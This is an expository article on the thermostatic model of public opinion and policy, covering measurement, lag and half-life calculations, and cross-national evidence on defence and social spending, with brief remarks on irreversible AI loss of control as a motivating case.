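# The thermostatic model of public opinion and policy, its lags, and what they imply for control of AI

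## Public preferences, public policy and the link between them

The thermostatic model is a political science theory of how public opinion and government policy affect each other. Christopher Wlezien set it out in the mid-1990s, and Soroka and Wlezien tested it in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010) on polls and budgets from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. They compare the public to a thermostat and policymakers to a furnace. When policy falls short of the level people prefer, they call for more, policymakers supply it, and demand fades as policy nears that level. When policy overshoots, the reverse happens. Political scientists call the public's response to policy *public responsiveness* and the government's response to public opinion *policy representation*.

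To check either side against the record, a researcher needs measures of what people want and what the government does, repeated over many years. Several measures of each exist, and they can give quite different results.

### Measuring what people want

Pollsters can ask for an absolute position on a policy, such as whether the state should ban assault weapons or how many dollars an hour the minimum wage should be. The answers indicate people's *preferred level* of the policy. Pollsters can also ask a relative question, such as whether the government spends too much, too little, or about the right amount on schools. The answers show only people's *relative preference*, which is whether they want more or less of the policy than they now have.

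Survey organisations often ask about relative preferences because people cannot easily express absolute ones in most areas of policy, though they may well have them (Soroka 2017, *The Importance and Variability of Public Responsiveness to Policy*). Few citizens could name the right defence budget in billions of dollars, but many more can say whether the present one seems too big.

Researchers usually summarize the answers as *net support*, the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". If 45 percent of respondents think the government spends too little on schools and 20 percent think it spends too much, net support is +25. This figure is convenient but loses some information, because a split of 30 to 5 also gives +25 even though far fewer people want any change.

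A relative answer depends on current policy as well as on the person giving it. Caughey and Warshaw (2022) illustrate this with education in *Dynamic Democracy*, a study of opinion and policy in the American states since the 1930s. When a state raises its spending on schools, support for further increases generally drops, because fewer people now prefer a level above the actual one, even if nobody has changed their mind about how much the state should spend. So net support can stay flat for decades while the level of spending people want changes. Soroka gives the example of welfare spending in the United States, where net support shows no lasting rise over some forty years. He and Wlezien combined individual survey answers with annual figures on the economy and on welfare spending, then removed the part of the answers that current policy explained. They estimate that the preferred level of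 welfare spending rose, largely in step with economic conditions. Respondents did not report this level directly, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the statistical model.

Question wording also affects the answers. Caughey and Warshaw report that in the mid-1980s over 60 percent of Americans thought the government spent too little on "assistance to the poor", while only about 20 percent thought it spent too little on "welfare". Neither number is obviously the true one, so it is safer to follow one question, in the same words, from year to year, and to trust the changes more than the level. But Wlezien (2017), in *The public may not be getting the policies they want*, warns that in some policy areas people's calls for more spending are unrelated to what the government already does, so the answers there cannot show whether the public wants more or less.

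Pollsters rarely ask a question in the same words for long. In Caughey and Warshaw's data on economic issues, 97 percent of the possible combinations of question and year were empty. To get around such gaps, James Stimson, a political scientist at the University of North Carolina, merged many questions into a single series that runs from liberal to conservative, which he calls *public mood*. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Stimson*, the method compares answers to questions that pollsters asked in both of two periods, does the same with a different set of questions for the next pair of periods, and links the comparisons into a chain, so no question has to span the whole series. The underlying database holds nearly 400 questions, asked almost 8,000 times over 70 years, according to Stimson and Coggins in *Policy Moods*. The annual series on Stimson's *Data* page covers 1952 to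 2024. Tesler (2025) points out in *Americans are in an unusually liberal fiscal policy mood* that mood was most conservative in 1952 and 1980. The Comparative Agendas Project's *Policy Mood Dataset Updated* (2019) reports that the 2018 figure was the most liberal annual figure up to that time, just above 1961.

Public mood tracks the general drift of opinion well but is a poor guide to any one issue. Tesler observes that between 2020 and 2024, Americans moved to the right on immigration while their support for government services stayed near record highs. Mood also has no natural unit, so it cannot be compared directly with a policy such as the minimum wage. It can show whether policy and opinion move together but not how far apart they are.

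### What counts as policy

Caughey and Warshaw count as policy only what a state government more or less directly controls. They count a law on school attendance but not the high school graduation rate, because much besides government affects it. They also leave out laws that are still on the books but have no force because a court struck them down or federal law overrides them. Their 186 policies include taxes, spending programmes, mandates and prohibitions. Soroka and Wlezien instead use government budgets, which are measured in a common unit and available every year. But budgets can miss policy changes that involve little spending, such as a much stricter safety rule.

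A single decision also passes through several stages, and a researcher may date the policy to any of them. With spending, a legislature first votes an appropriation, which authorizes an agency to commit money. The agency then signs contracts, and the treasury pays the bills as they fall due. Salaries are paid within the year, but payments for a warship may stretch over many years. Policy will therefore appear to change sooner in a study of appropriations than in a study of money spent.

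Regulation involves more steps. After a president or governor signs a law, it may not take effect until a later date, and it often leaves the details to an agency. A US federal agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites comments, revises the draft and issues a final rule, which gives companies time to comply. Opponents may sue, and a court can suspend the rule while it hears the case. Even once the rule is in force, an agency with few inspectors, or with leaders who have little interest in the rule, may not act on most violations.

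A policy can take years to come into full effect even when the government has no rule to write, as minimum wages show. California raised its minimum wage from $8 to $15 an hour in a series of increases between 2014 and 2022, according to *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* (2023). New York took a similar seven and a half years to raise its minimum for fast food workers from $7.25 to $15. Estimates of how quickly a state acted can therefore differ by years, depending on whether they date the policy to the governor's signature or the first $15 paycheck. An estimate of how long policy takes to follow opinion means little unless the researcher specifies which stage counts as the policy's date.

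### Responsiveness, congruence and proximity

With measures of both opinion and policy, a researcher can ask whether policy moves when opinion moves (*responsiveness*), whether policy matches what the majority favours (*congruence*), or how far apart policy and opinion are (*proximity*). Caughey and Warshaw use "proximity" for both congruence and distance, but keeping them separate avoids some confusion, because a law can score well on one test and badly on another.

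The minimum wage is a convenient example because preferences and policy can both be stated in dollars. Caughey and Warshaw imagine a state whose minimum wage is always two dollars lower than the public prefers. When the public's preferred wage rises by a dollar, so does the legal one, so policy is perfectly responsive even though the public never gets the wage it wants. A state can also react so strongly that its minimum wage swings from far too low to far too high. The table uses invented figures to illustrate both cases and a third in which the public gets what it wants by luck.

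| Case | Wage the public prefers | Legal minimum wage | Change in the law per dollar of change in opinion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shortfall | $10, then $11 | $8, then $9 | $1 | $2 too low in both years |
| Overreaction | $10, then $15 | $5, then $20 | $3 | $5 too low, then $5 too high |
| Luck | $10, then $11 | $11, then $11 | none | $1 too high, then no gap |

Actual minimum wages come close to the constant shortfall. Simonovits, Guess and Nagler (2019), in *Responsiveness without Representation*, estimated the minimum wage that people in each US state preferred and compared it with the legal one. According to the Concord Monitor, they told respondents their state's current minimum and then asked an open-ended question about what it should be. States where people wanted higher minimum wages had higher ones, but the legal minimum was below the preferred one in every state,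 by about two dollars on average. Mentioning the current figure may have pulled some answers toward it, in which case the true gap would be larger. The gap was $2.56 in states where citizens cannot put legislation on the ballot themselves and 90 cents smaller in states where they can.

That study only compared states with one another. *Stability and change in the opinion–policy relationship* (Simonovits and Bor, 2023) followed them over time, with measurements for 2014, 2016, 2019 and 2021. Preferred wages rose markedly. On average across the states, legal wages kept close pace, so the gap stayed about the same. But in many states the law fell further behind opinion, while in others it rose faster than opinion and closed the gap.

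A steady gap between the minimum wage people prefer and the legal one could come from delay rather than from legislators always aiming low. Suppose that the preferred wage rises by 50 cents a year, and that the law matches each rise exactly but four years late. The law will then be two dollars too low throughout the climb. Surveys from those years would look the same whether the government was biased toward low wages or merely slow. The difference would show only once preferences levelled off, when the slow government would catch up and the biased one would not. On average, preferences rose during the years that Simonovits and Bor studied, so the stable gap they found fits either explanation, or a mixture. The ballot-measure result does not settle the question, because ballot measures let voters bypass both reluctant and slow legislators.

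Congruence, meaning a match between policy and majority opinion, suits policies that a state either has or lacks. Caughey and Warshaw report that in 2019 a majority in every US state supported laws against discrimination toward gay people in housing, employment and credit, but only 23 states banned it in housing, 22 in employment and 15 in credit. Across the 72 policies for which they could pair a law with a survey question about that same law, policy matched majority opinion 59 percent of the time. The match rate rises from about 40 percent when an issue first reaches the political agenda to about 70 percent three decades later. These percentages depend on which questions pollsters ask. Pollsters prefer controversial subjects, where law and opinion are more likely to be at odds, but they also prefer subjects of high *salience*, which matter to the public and attract attention, and governments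 may respond more quickly on these. Caughey and Warshaw find it hard to judge which bias is larger. Congruence is also a coarse measure, because a state that ignores 51 percent of its citizens scores the same as one that ignores 90 percent.

### How opinion reaches policy

Voters can change policy by changing the people in office. Edmund Burke, the political philosopher, represented Bristol in the British Parliament from 1774 to 1780. He believed a representative should listen to his constituents' advice but need not follow it. He rarely visited the city, and he supported America during its war with Britain. By 1780, Soroka and Wlezien recount, he had no chance of re-election and withdrew.

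In the other channel, officeholders who expect to face the voters again can adjust their positions beforehand to avoid losing their seats, so policy can change without a change of personnel. Political scientists call policy representation observed over time *dynamic representation*, whichever channel produces it.

Caughey and Warshaw tried to measure how much each channel contributes in the states. They estimated how far policy moves when a state's public becomes more conservative or more liberal, then repeated the estimate holding constant which party controlled the state. This shrank the effect by a quarter at most, whereas most of it should have vanished if opinion worked mainly by putting a different party in power. The effect was also about the same in years that did not follow an election. They conclude that adaptation by incumbents is important and perhaps dominant, but concede that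 the estimates are imprecise and need strong assumptions. They also suspect that changes of party have become more important recently, because the two parties now govern more differently.

Incumbents can adapt only to what they believe voters want, and they may be wrong. The Concord Monitor cites research in which state and federal lawmakers thought the public was more conservative than it was, partly because business lobbyists and donors have far more access to them than ordinary citizens do.

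Both channels operated in the expansion of Medicaid, the programme that pays health care costs for Americans on low incomes, but in Wisconsin neither worked. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered states money to cover millions more people, and the Supreme Court left each state free to refuse. Caughey and Warshaw find majority support for expansion in every state, yet only 26 states had expanded by the end of 2014, and another twelve by the end of 2021. In Alaska and Maine, new governors from outside the Republican Party expanded the programme by executive order. In Indiana, Republicans already in power expanded it. Voters in Idaho, Utah, Oklahoma, Missouri and Nebraska bypassed their legislatures through ballot initiatives, which do not exist in US national politics. In Wisconsin, support rose from 69 percent in 2010 to 82 percent in 2020, but the Republican legislature still refused. Its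 districts were drawn so heavily in Republicans' favour that Democrats twice won the popular vote without winning control.

Delays like these do harm while they last. A worker on an outdated minimum wage loses income every week, and a Wisconsin resident without Medicaid may go without treatment. But the legislature can still pass the law later, and policy then matches what people wanted. Late correction is tolerable to the extent that a mistake can be undone. Some researchers argue that one kind of mistake with artificial intelligence could not be undone. If people lost the ability to correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests, which these researchers call *loss of control*, it might be that no later election or statute could restore it. If they are right, a majority could form in time and still get its law too late, and whether voters had any influence on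 the outcome would depend on how many years passed between a change in opinion and an enforced rule.

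## The thermostatic model and how a lag is calculated

To count those years, a researcher needs a model of how opinion and policy affect each other over time. The thermostatic model is one, and the idea behind it comes from the study of machines that correct their own errors.

### From steering to the thermostat

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, applied that idea to government in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (Fowell 1985), which builds a model of the US Congress on Deutsch's book, identifies "steering" as one of the problems Deutsch thought were increasingly pressing for governments. A helmsman steers by comparing the ship's heading with the course he wants, turning the wheel, and then checking the heading again, because wind and current may have changed it and he may have turned too far.

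David Easton described a similar loop while looking for a general theory of politics. He offered "a mere orientation" to such a theory in *An Approach to the Analysis of Political Systems* (1957) and developed it in *A Framework for Political Analysis* (1965). He treated what the public asks for as the inputs of a political system and what the government does as its outputs, which then affect the next round of inputs.

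Thirty years later, Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, credited both men and turned the loop into a testable equation. He used the US federal budget because Congress sets it every year, it states each commitment in dollars, and pollsters had asked Americans about the same kinds of spending since 1973. Most earlier researchers had studied whether opinion moved policy, and he asked whether policy also moved opinion. He conceded that such a mechanical model might seem "far too stylized", since it assumes that ordinary citizens know more about policy than many public opinion researchers thought they did.

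Soroka and Wlezien later studied the public's response to policy together with the government's response to public opinion, first in a 2004 working paper with the same title as their 2010 book.

### The two equations

The equation for the public is

R(t) = P*(t) − P(t)

where t is the year, P(t) is the level of policy in that year, P*(t) is the level the public prefers, and R(t) is the relative preference. If the government spends 60 on defence, in whatever unit, and the public prefers 100, then R is 40 and people ask for more. At zero they are content, and below zero they ask for cuts. Wlezien defines the public's preferred level as the median. If everyone stood in a line from the person who wants the least defence spending to the person who wants the most, P* would be the level that suits the person in the middle. He does not suppose that people carry a dollar figure in their heads, which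 he says "would border on the absurd", only that some want more than others.

R rises when people want more, and it rises equally when the government cuts what they already have. Wlezien originally wrote the equation in yearly changes, ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP, where Δ means "change in". Polls measure R, usually as net support, and budgets measure P, but no survey measures P*, so he needed stand-ins for it. For defence, he used the share of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the share who liked it. For social programmes, he used people's expectations of business conditions over the next five years. If the model is right, net support should fall when spending rises and the stand-in stays the same. The theory predicts the direction of this effect but not its size, because R is measured in percentage points and P in dollars.

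The equation for the government is

ΔP(t) = a + b·R(t−1) + other causes

where ΔP(t) is the change in policy from year t−1 to year t, and R(t−1) is the public's relative preference in the earlier year. The number b measures how strongly the government responds. If P and R share a unit, b is the share of the gap that the government closes in a year. A government with b at 0 ignores the public, and one with b at 1 closes the whole gap at the next opportunity.

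The number a is the change that would happen even if the public were content, such as spending that grows because more people qualify for a benefit. Soroka and Wlezien include the party in power and the size of the public debt as other causes. They estimate that, with opinion the same, the yearly change in US defence spending was about $12 billion (in 1996 prices) lower under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones.

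Any cause that pushes steadily in one direction keeps policy away from the level people prefer. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2. Policy then rises past P* and stops five units above it, where R is −5 and opinion pushes policy down by 1 a year, exactly cancelling the upward drift. The public keeps asking for less and the government keeps responding, but policy never returns to P*.

A positive b shows that policy moved after opinion did, once the researcher has allowed for the other causes in the equation. It does not prove that politicians listen to the public. Soroka and Wlezien point out that politicians and the public may both be reacting to something else, such as a war.

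### How long a gap lasts

The simplest case has a fixed target. Suppose P* stays at 100, policy starts at 60, a is zero, b is 0.2 and nothing else intervenes. The gap is 40, so in the first year the government adds a fifth of it, 8, and policy rises to 68. The gap is now 32 and the next addition is 6.4, then 5.1, then 4.1. Demand falls as policy rises, and the additions shrink with it. After three years 51 percent of the gap remains, and after four years 41 percent.

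Each year's gap is 1 − b times the one before. After n years the remaining gap is therefore the original one multiplied by (1 − b)^n. The half-life is the n that makes this factor one half, which logarithms give directly:

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − b)

With b at 0.2, this is −0.693 divided by −0.223, or about 3.1 years. Replacing 0.5 with 0.1 gives the time the government takes to close 90 percent of the gap, about 10.3 years. The formula holds for any b between 0 and 1 and describes smooth adjustment. A government that sets its budget once a year would instead pass the halfway mark at its fourth annual change.

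| Share of the gap closed each year (b) | Half-life in years | Years to close 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.5 | 44.9 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 21.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

The same error in b changes the half-life far more when b is small. An estimate of 0.35 when the true value is 0.3 understates the half-life by about four months, but an estimate of 0.1 when the true value is 0.05 understates it by about seven years. Researchers can therefore estimate the half-life much less precisely for governments that respond slowly.

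The same government may also respond faster on some issues than on others. To allow for this, Soroka and Wlezien multiply R by the salience of the issue, S, which runs from 0 to 1, so the effective response is b times S. If b is 0.2 and S is 0.5, the effective response is 0.1, and the half-life rises from 3.1 years to 6.6.

In real data P and R have no common unit, so a researcher cannot read b directly from the policy equation. Soroka and Wlezien instead multiply two estimates. For US domestic programmes taken together, one extra point of net support brought about $1.395 billion more spending in the following year, in 1996 prices, and each extra billion dollars then lowered net support by 0.219 points. The spending that follows a one-point rise in net support therefore lowers it by 0.306 points. About 31 percent of the gap closes in a year, which gives a half-life of just under two years.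 The dollars cancel out in the multiplication, so countries with different currencies can be compared. The same calculation gives half-lives of about two years for the United Kingdom and seven for Canada.

### Delay and overshoot

*Delay* is the time between a change in opinion and the start of the resulting change in policy, which the half-life leaves out. A study could fairly describe a government as four years behind if it does nothing for four years and then closes the whole gap at once, or if it starts immediately and closes the gap with a half-life of four years. After three years, the first government has closed none of the gap and the second has closed 41 percent. After five years, the first has closed all of it and the second 58 percent.

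The policy equation already contains a short delay, because the government acts on last year's gap. With this delay, policy overshoots only if b is greater than 1. If b is 1.5 and the gap is 40, the government adds 60, which leaves policy 20 too high, then cuts 30, which leaves it 10 too low. If b is greater than 2, each error is larger than the last, but a government would have to react very strongly for that to happen.

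If the delay is one year longer, the government acts on the gap of two years ago, so that ΔP(t) = b·R(t−2). A much milder response is then enough to make policy overshoot. The table shows how much of the gap remains after a sudden change in what the public wants, as a percentage of the original gap. A negative number means that policy has gone past the preferred level.

| Years since the gap opened | b = 0.2, acting on last year's gap | b = 0.2, one further year of delay | b = 0.5, acting on last year's gap | b = 0.5, one further year of delay |
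|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 64 | 80 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 51 | 60 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 41 | 44 | 6 | −25 |
| 5 | 33 | 32 | 3 | −25 |
| 6 | 26 | 23 | 2 | −13 |
| 7 | 21 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 17 | 12 | 0 | 6 |

In the last column, policy is exactly right in year 3. But in year 4 the government is responding to the complaints of year 2, when policy was still 50 short, so it adds another 25 that nobody wants. It then spends several years undoing the excess. With b at 0.2, the extra year causes no overshoot, and the delayed government catches up with the undelayed one by year 5 because it keeps acting on older and larger gaps.

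Policy overshoots if b is greater than 0.25. With one extra year of delay, each gap equals the previous gap minus b times the one before that. Suppose the gap shrinks by a constant factor x every year, so that successive gaps are 1, x and x². Then x² = x − b, or b = x(1 − x). The largest value x(1 − x) can take is 0.25, when x is one half. If b is greater than that, no constant factor exists and the gap has to pass through zero. With b at 0.3, policy overshoots by about 1 percent of the original gap. With b at 1, it swings back and forth forever in a six-year cycle. With two extra years of delay, the threshold falls to about 0.15, so a government with b at 0.2 also overshoots, by about 4 percent.

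Engineers also face this trade-off and call b the *gain*, which American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* defines as the size of the correction for an error of a given size. The policy equation is a form of integral control, in which corrections accumulate for as long as the error lasts. In the article's example, a car that cannot hold 60 miles an hour uphill then does 80 down the other side. Engineers damp such swings by adding a component that resists rapid change. Officials can do something similar by taking into account measures they have passed that have not yet taken effect.

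Policy can overshoot if officials act on old demands, or if they act promptly but demand is slow to fade afterwards. A delay that comes after demand has faded does not cause overshoot. Wlezien found that opinion on defence responded to appropriations and did not respond separately when the treasury paid out the money. If so, the years that a shipyard takes to build a warship would not cause overshoot, because people stop asking for more when Congress approves the funds.

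*Momentum and control*, a conceptual paper with examples from the news, argues more broadly that lags and distortions in democratic elections and regulation easily overwhelm the feedback that control depends on. The thresholds above suggest that whether this happens depends on the strength of the response as well as the length of the lag. Policy that responds weakly to old information stays wrong for a long time, while a strong response makes it err first in one direction and then in the other.

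In Wlezien's data, American opinion on spending swung widely, becoming more conservative through the 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s. He took this as a sign that policy only partly followed opinion, since preferences would otherwise have settled quickly. Delay could produce such swings, but so could parties that alternate in office and push policy past the public's preferred level in opposite directions. Swings in opinion alone are therefore weak evidence of delay.

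### A moving target

The public's preferred level seldom stays fixed. Suppose that P* rises by a constant amount d every year, with b at 0.2 and d at 2, and that policy starts at P*. A year later the gap is 2. The government then closes a fifth of that, but P* rises by another 2, so the gap becomes 3.6, and the year after that 4.9. The gap keeps growing toward 10, where the government's yearly adjustment of a fifth of the gap, or 2, matches the rise in P*. In general the gap settles at d/b.

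In this case policy never catches up with P*, even though the government responds every year and in the right direction. It ends up 1/b years behind, which is five years if b is 0.2. If policy also drifts by itself, the gap settles at (d − a)/b, so enough built-in growth in a budget can eliminate the gap.

This gives a third possible explanation for the steady gap in minimum wages, besides legislators copying each rise in the preferred wage years late or always aiming below it. If the preferred wage rises by 50 cents a year, a legislature with b at 0.25 ends up two dollars behind. Once the preferred wage stopped rising, this legislature would close a quarter of the remaining gap each year, while one that copied each rise four years late would close the whole gap within four years.

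Wlezien estimated how fast the target moves in American budgets. If attitudes to the Soviet Union had held steady and real appropriations had not changed, net support for defence spending would have risen by about 11.5 points a year. Each 1 percent increase in appropriations reduced that rise by 2.7 points, so appropriations had to grow by about 4.3 percent a year to keep net support level. For social programmes the figure was 8.1 percent. He notes that this was faster than the economy grew, and suggests that people may want more public spending as they get richer, though he did not test this.

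If the preferred level of defence spending grew by 4.3 percent a year and the government had a b of 0.2, spending would settle about 18 percent below what the public wanted. Polls would then show a majority for more spending every year, even though Congress was responding. Figures for US health spending are consistent with this. Soroka and Wlezien report that net support for more spending averaged +57 between 1976 and 1999, though real federal health spending in its highest year was more than three times that in its lowest. People may also support more health spending simply because it sounds good, so these figures do not show how far behind the government was.

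### The parts of a real lag

The equations reduce a long process to one number and one time step. People have to notice a change in the world, opinion has to shift, officials have to decide on a rule, the rule has to take effect, and an agency has to enforce it.

Whether the public notices a change in policy depends mostly on the news. Changes are harder to notice where several governments act on the same matter, as in a federation, because people may learn what one government has done and miss what another has done. In Wlezien's data, the public showed little sign of knowing what Congress decided about foreign aid or space exploration.

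People can notice something long before it changes what they want. In Wlezien's equation for defence, a rise in dislike of the Soviet Union increased support for defence spending in the same year, and by nearly as much again the year after. So even an attentive public took more than a year to adjust fully to a new view of the threat.

The policy equation describes only the decision by officials, and appropriations come closest to recording it. Outlays, the money actually spent, also depend on things that politicians cannot foresee or control. In one version of their model, Soroka and Wlezien find a clear effect of opinion on US defence appropriations but no reliable effect on outlays. They had to use outlays to compare countries because Canada and the United Kingdom did not publish appropriations figures, and they warn that this makes representation harder to detect.

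Enforcement is in neither equation, so neither records a delay at that step.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people take half a year to notice a problem and opinion takes another year to shift. Officials then take two years to pass a law, which takes effect a year later, and an agency starts enforcing it half a year after that. The total delay is five years. A study that measures only from the shift in the polls to the president's signature would record two. If the law then closes a fifth of the remaining gap each year, the half-life adds about three years, so closing half of the gap takes about eight years in total. The total is shorter if steps overlap, as when officials begin drafting before opinion has shifted.

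### What yearly data can show

Most of the research uses one figure per year for opinion and one for policy, so a reaction that takes three weeks can look identical to one that takes ten months. Whether a reaction is recorded in the same year as its cause or in the next depends on when pollsters did their interviews and when the fiscal year began.

Wlezien found an example in US opinion on defence. The General Social Survey, a large academic survey, interviewed people between February and April. The Roper polling firm asked the same question in December, soon after Congress had settled the year's appropriations. Most of the public's reaction in the spring survey was already visible in the December poll, so people had responded within weeks or a few months.

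Averaging over the year can hide such a reaction completely. Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett, two political scientists, combined each year's polls on defence spending into one figure and found that the public did not adjust to policy. Wlezien attributes this partly to the averaging. Congress decides on next year's budget toward the end of this year, and demand drops soon afterwards. A yearly average mixes polls taken before and after the decision, which he argues masks the effect of policy on opinion and exaggerates the effect of opinion on policy.

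Gaps in the polls make the timing even less certain. The General Social Survey ran nearly every year until 1994 and every other year after that. In the United Kingdom, the data came from Gallup, which asked its question in only 13 years and stopped in 1995. Soroka and Wlezien filled missing years by drawing a straight line between the nearest polls. They report that this has little effect on the general pattern of results. But the method makes a sudden change of opinion look gradual, which could easily move the apparent date of the change by a year.

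The R(t−1) in the policy equation is an assumption about the budget calendar, not a finding that policy follows opinion by one year. Governments make most of the decisions about a fiscal year during the year before, so Soroka and Wlezien matched each change in spending with opinion at the time of those decisions. They say they expect politicians to respond to current opinion. The lag is the time between deciding on a budget and spending it, and they would have included it even if politicians responded to opinion immediately.

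To measure a delay, a researcher would have to fit the equation with opinion from one, two, three or more years earlier and compare the results. This is difficult with budget data because net support usually changes slowly, so the figures for neighbouring years are similar and several delays may fit almost equally well. The series are also short. For domestic spending as a whole, Soroka and Wlezien had 25 yearly changes for the United States, 18 for the United Kingdom and 13 for Canada. If the true delay is longer than the one in the equation, the estimate of b is partly distorted, so the half-life calculated from it is unreliable too.

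### What the model assumes

The model works only if people perceive policy, because the R they express is strictly the difference between what they want and what they believe they have. If they do not notice a change in policy, their demand stays the same after the government has met it, and a government with a positive b keeps adding the same amount every year. Soroka and Wlezien therefore regard the public's reaction as a condition of meaningful representation, because politicians could learn little from demands unrelated to what they had already done. Individuals do not need to know the budget, as long as their errors roughly cancel out and the average moves in the right direction.

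The model also assumes that policy can go down as well as up. Soroka and Wlezien compare policymakers to "the furnace or air conditioning unit", and a house with only a furnace cannot cool a room that is too hot. Budgets fit this assumption fairly well, since legislatures can cut them. Policies like the minimum wage fit it less well because legislatures seldom cut it outright, although inflation lowers its real value if they leave it alone. The equation also uses the same b for demands for more and demands for less, and for small gaps and large ones. A government that ignores small gaps and reacts only to large ones would change policy in jumps, which a single b cannot describe.

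Finally, the model assumes that errors can be undone. A gap of any size shrinks by the same fraction each year and has no further effect once it has closed. In the example with a gap of 40 and b at 0.2, the yearly shortfalls of 40, 32, 25.6 and so on add up to 200, or five years at the original gap, but neither equation includes this loss. The omission is tolerable for school spending, where a legislature can restore the money even though some pupils will have left in the meantime, but not for conservation spending, where a species may die out before the gap closes.

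Loss of control over AI would also break this assumption. When an error is irreversible, the outcome depends on how much of the gap the government closes before a particular date, which neither the half-life nor the delay alone determines. Suppose the date is five years away, policy takes two years to start moving, and b is 0.2. The government then has time for three annual steps, which close 49 percent of the gap.

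## Does the public adjust when policy changes?

The polling evidence that public demand for spending falls as spending rises is strongest for American defence and weaker for individual social programmes. Few people follow budgets, so this response can't be assumed, and researchers disagree about whether people react to policy or mostly to the party in power.

### American opinion and budgets, 1977 to 1991

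In his 1995 article, Wlezien compared answers to the General Social Survey with Congress's yearly appropriations, adjusted for inflation. The survey asked about defence and five social programmes: big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. Organized budget figures for the social programmes begin in 1976, so he could study 15 yearly changes for each, from 1977 to 1991. He estimated how much net support changed when appropriations rose by 1 percent, holding constant his stand-ins for the public's preferred level of spending.

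For defence, Wlezien estimated that net support falls by 2.70 points for each 1 percent rise in appropriations, with a margin of error from about 1.8 to 3.6 points. The estimate fell only slightly, to 2.46 points, when he left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases. He had only 15 observations, so one unusual episode, most obviously President Reagan's military build-up, could have produced the whole result. The relationship also held, though less neatly, when he dropped the measure of hostility to the Soviet Union.

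The public's influence on spending cannot explain this result. If Congress spends more on defence when people ask for it, high demand will go with high spending. That would hide a thermostatic reaction, so the true reaction may be stronger than the estimate.

For the social programmes, by contrast, a 1 percent rise in a programme's own budget went with a fall of only 0.03 points in net support, which could easily be due to chance. Welfare was the only programme where the reaction to its own budget was statistically significant. But when Wlezien replaced each programme's budget with the total for all five, a 1 percent rise lowered net support by 0.18 points, and the effect was significant and similar across the programmes. Even support for welfare spending followed the total more closely than it followed the welfare budget. He suspects that people pick up only general news, for instance that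 Reagan cut "social programs", and apply it to all of them.

The public reacted about one fifteenth as strongly to social spending as to defence spending. Better educated people reacted more to social spending, while people at all levels of education reacted to defence spending. Neither the president's budget requests nor the treasury's payments had a separate effect on opinion, so people seem to have reacted to what Congress decided.

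Events in one policy area can also change relative preferences in another. When Americans wanted more defence because they disliked the Soviet Union more, their support for social spending fell, even though social budgets had not changed. The effect did not run the other way, from social spending to defence. Demand for a programme can therefore fall without the government having satisfied it.

### Britain and Canada

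Soroka and Wlezien repeated the test in three countries in their 2004 working paper. They predicted that the British would react most, Americans less, and Canadians least, because changes in policy are harder to notice where power is more decentralized. In Britain, the central government made nearly all the relevant decisions until devolution at the end of the 1990s. The United States is a federation, and Canada is an even more decentralized one.

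The table shows the estimated change in net support, in points, when spending on a programme rises by one billion in the national currency, adjusted for inflation. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Programme | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | −0.21 | −15.0 | +4.0* |
| Welfare | −0.77 | no data | −1.2 |
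| Health | −0.14 | −4.0 | −0.4* |
| Education | −0.40 | −5.6 | −0.5* |
| Environment | −1.67 | no data | −6.3 |
| Big cities | −1.19 | no data | no data |
| Roads or transport | no data | −3.3* | −1.9* |

The sizes of the estimates are hard to compare across a row, since a billion pounds was a much larger share of Britain's defence budget than a billion dollars was of America's. Comparing down a column can mislead too. Americans appear to react far more to a billion dollars for the environment than to a billion for health, but health budgets changed by much larger amounts, so each billion mattered less. It is safer to count the estimates that are negative and significant. All six estimates for the United States are, as are three of four for Britain, but only two of six for Canada.

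The Canadian result for defence shows how fragile such estimates can be. When the equation includes a steady upward trend, Canadians seem to want more defence when they already get more, though the effect is not significant. Without the trend, the estimate becomes −3.6 and falls just short of significance. The trend, the level of spending and dislike of Russia moved so closely together that 17 or 18 years of data were too few to separate their effects.

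Soroka and Wlezien then asked whether people react to spending on each programme or only to social spending in general. They split each programme's spending into the part that moved with the other social programmes and the part specific to that programme. The British reacted to both parts for health and education, so they apparently noticed what happened to each programme. Americans clearly reacted to both parts only for welfare, and for education and the environment they reacted only to the common part. Canadians reacted to the common part for every programme, but to the specific part only for welfare.

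This ordering fits the prediction about federalism, but it covers only three countries, which also differ in many other ways. Canada's short data series also make a real reaction there harder to detect. *Federalism and Public Responsiveness to Policy* (Wlezien and Soroka 2010) provides more direct evidence. Canadians' views on federal welfare spending changed as much when the provinces changed their spending as when the federal government did. If a province cuts welfare, the federal government will therefore face calls to spend more even though it has changed nothing, and it can easily mistake those calls for a judgment of its own record.

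### How people could learn what the government has done

For years, the model's defenders had no direct evidence of how people learned about spending. Jason Barabas, reviewing *Degrees of Democracy*, objected that it contained "no direct examination of media messages", and another reviewer, Armen Hakhverdian, pointed out that it assumed the media passed the message on. Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien quote both reviewers in *Mass Media as a Source of Public Responsiveness*, which tries to fill the gap by analysing 35 years of news about American defence spending.

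Soroka and Wlezien's book *Information and Democracy* (2022) measures news coverage of changes in spending, using a method they described in a Niskanen Center interview, *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left* (2022). They collected stories from 17 newspapers and transcripts from six television stations, going back to 1980. A program picked out every sentence that contained a word about budgets, a word about a policy area such as defence, and a word for up or down. Their "media policy signal" is the number of "up" sentences in a fiscal year minus the number of "down" sentences, which is roughly what an attentive reader could have learned about the direction of spending. The program misread many single sentences, but the errors largely cancelled out over tens of thousands of them. A second program, trained on sentences that people had classified, produced yearly totals that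 correlated with the first program's at more than 0.8 in every area.

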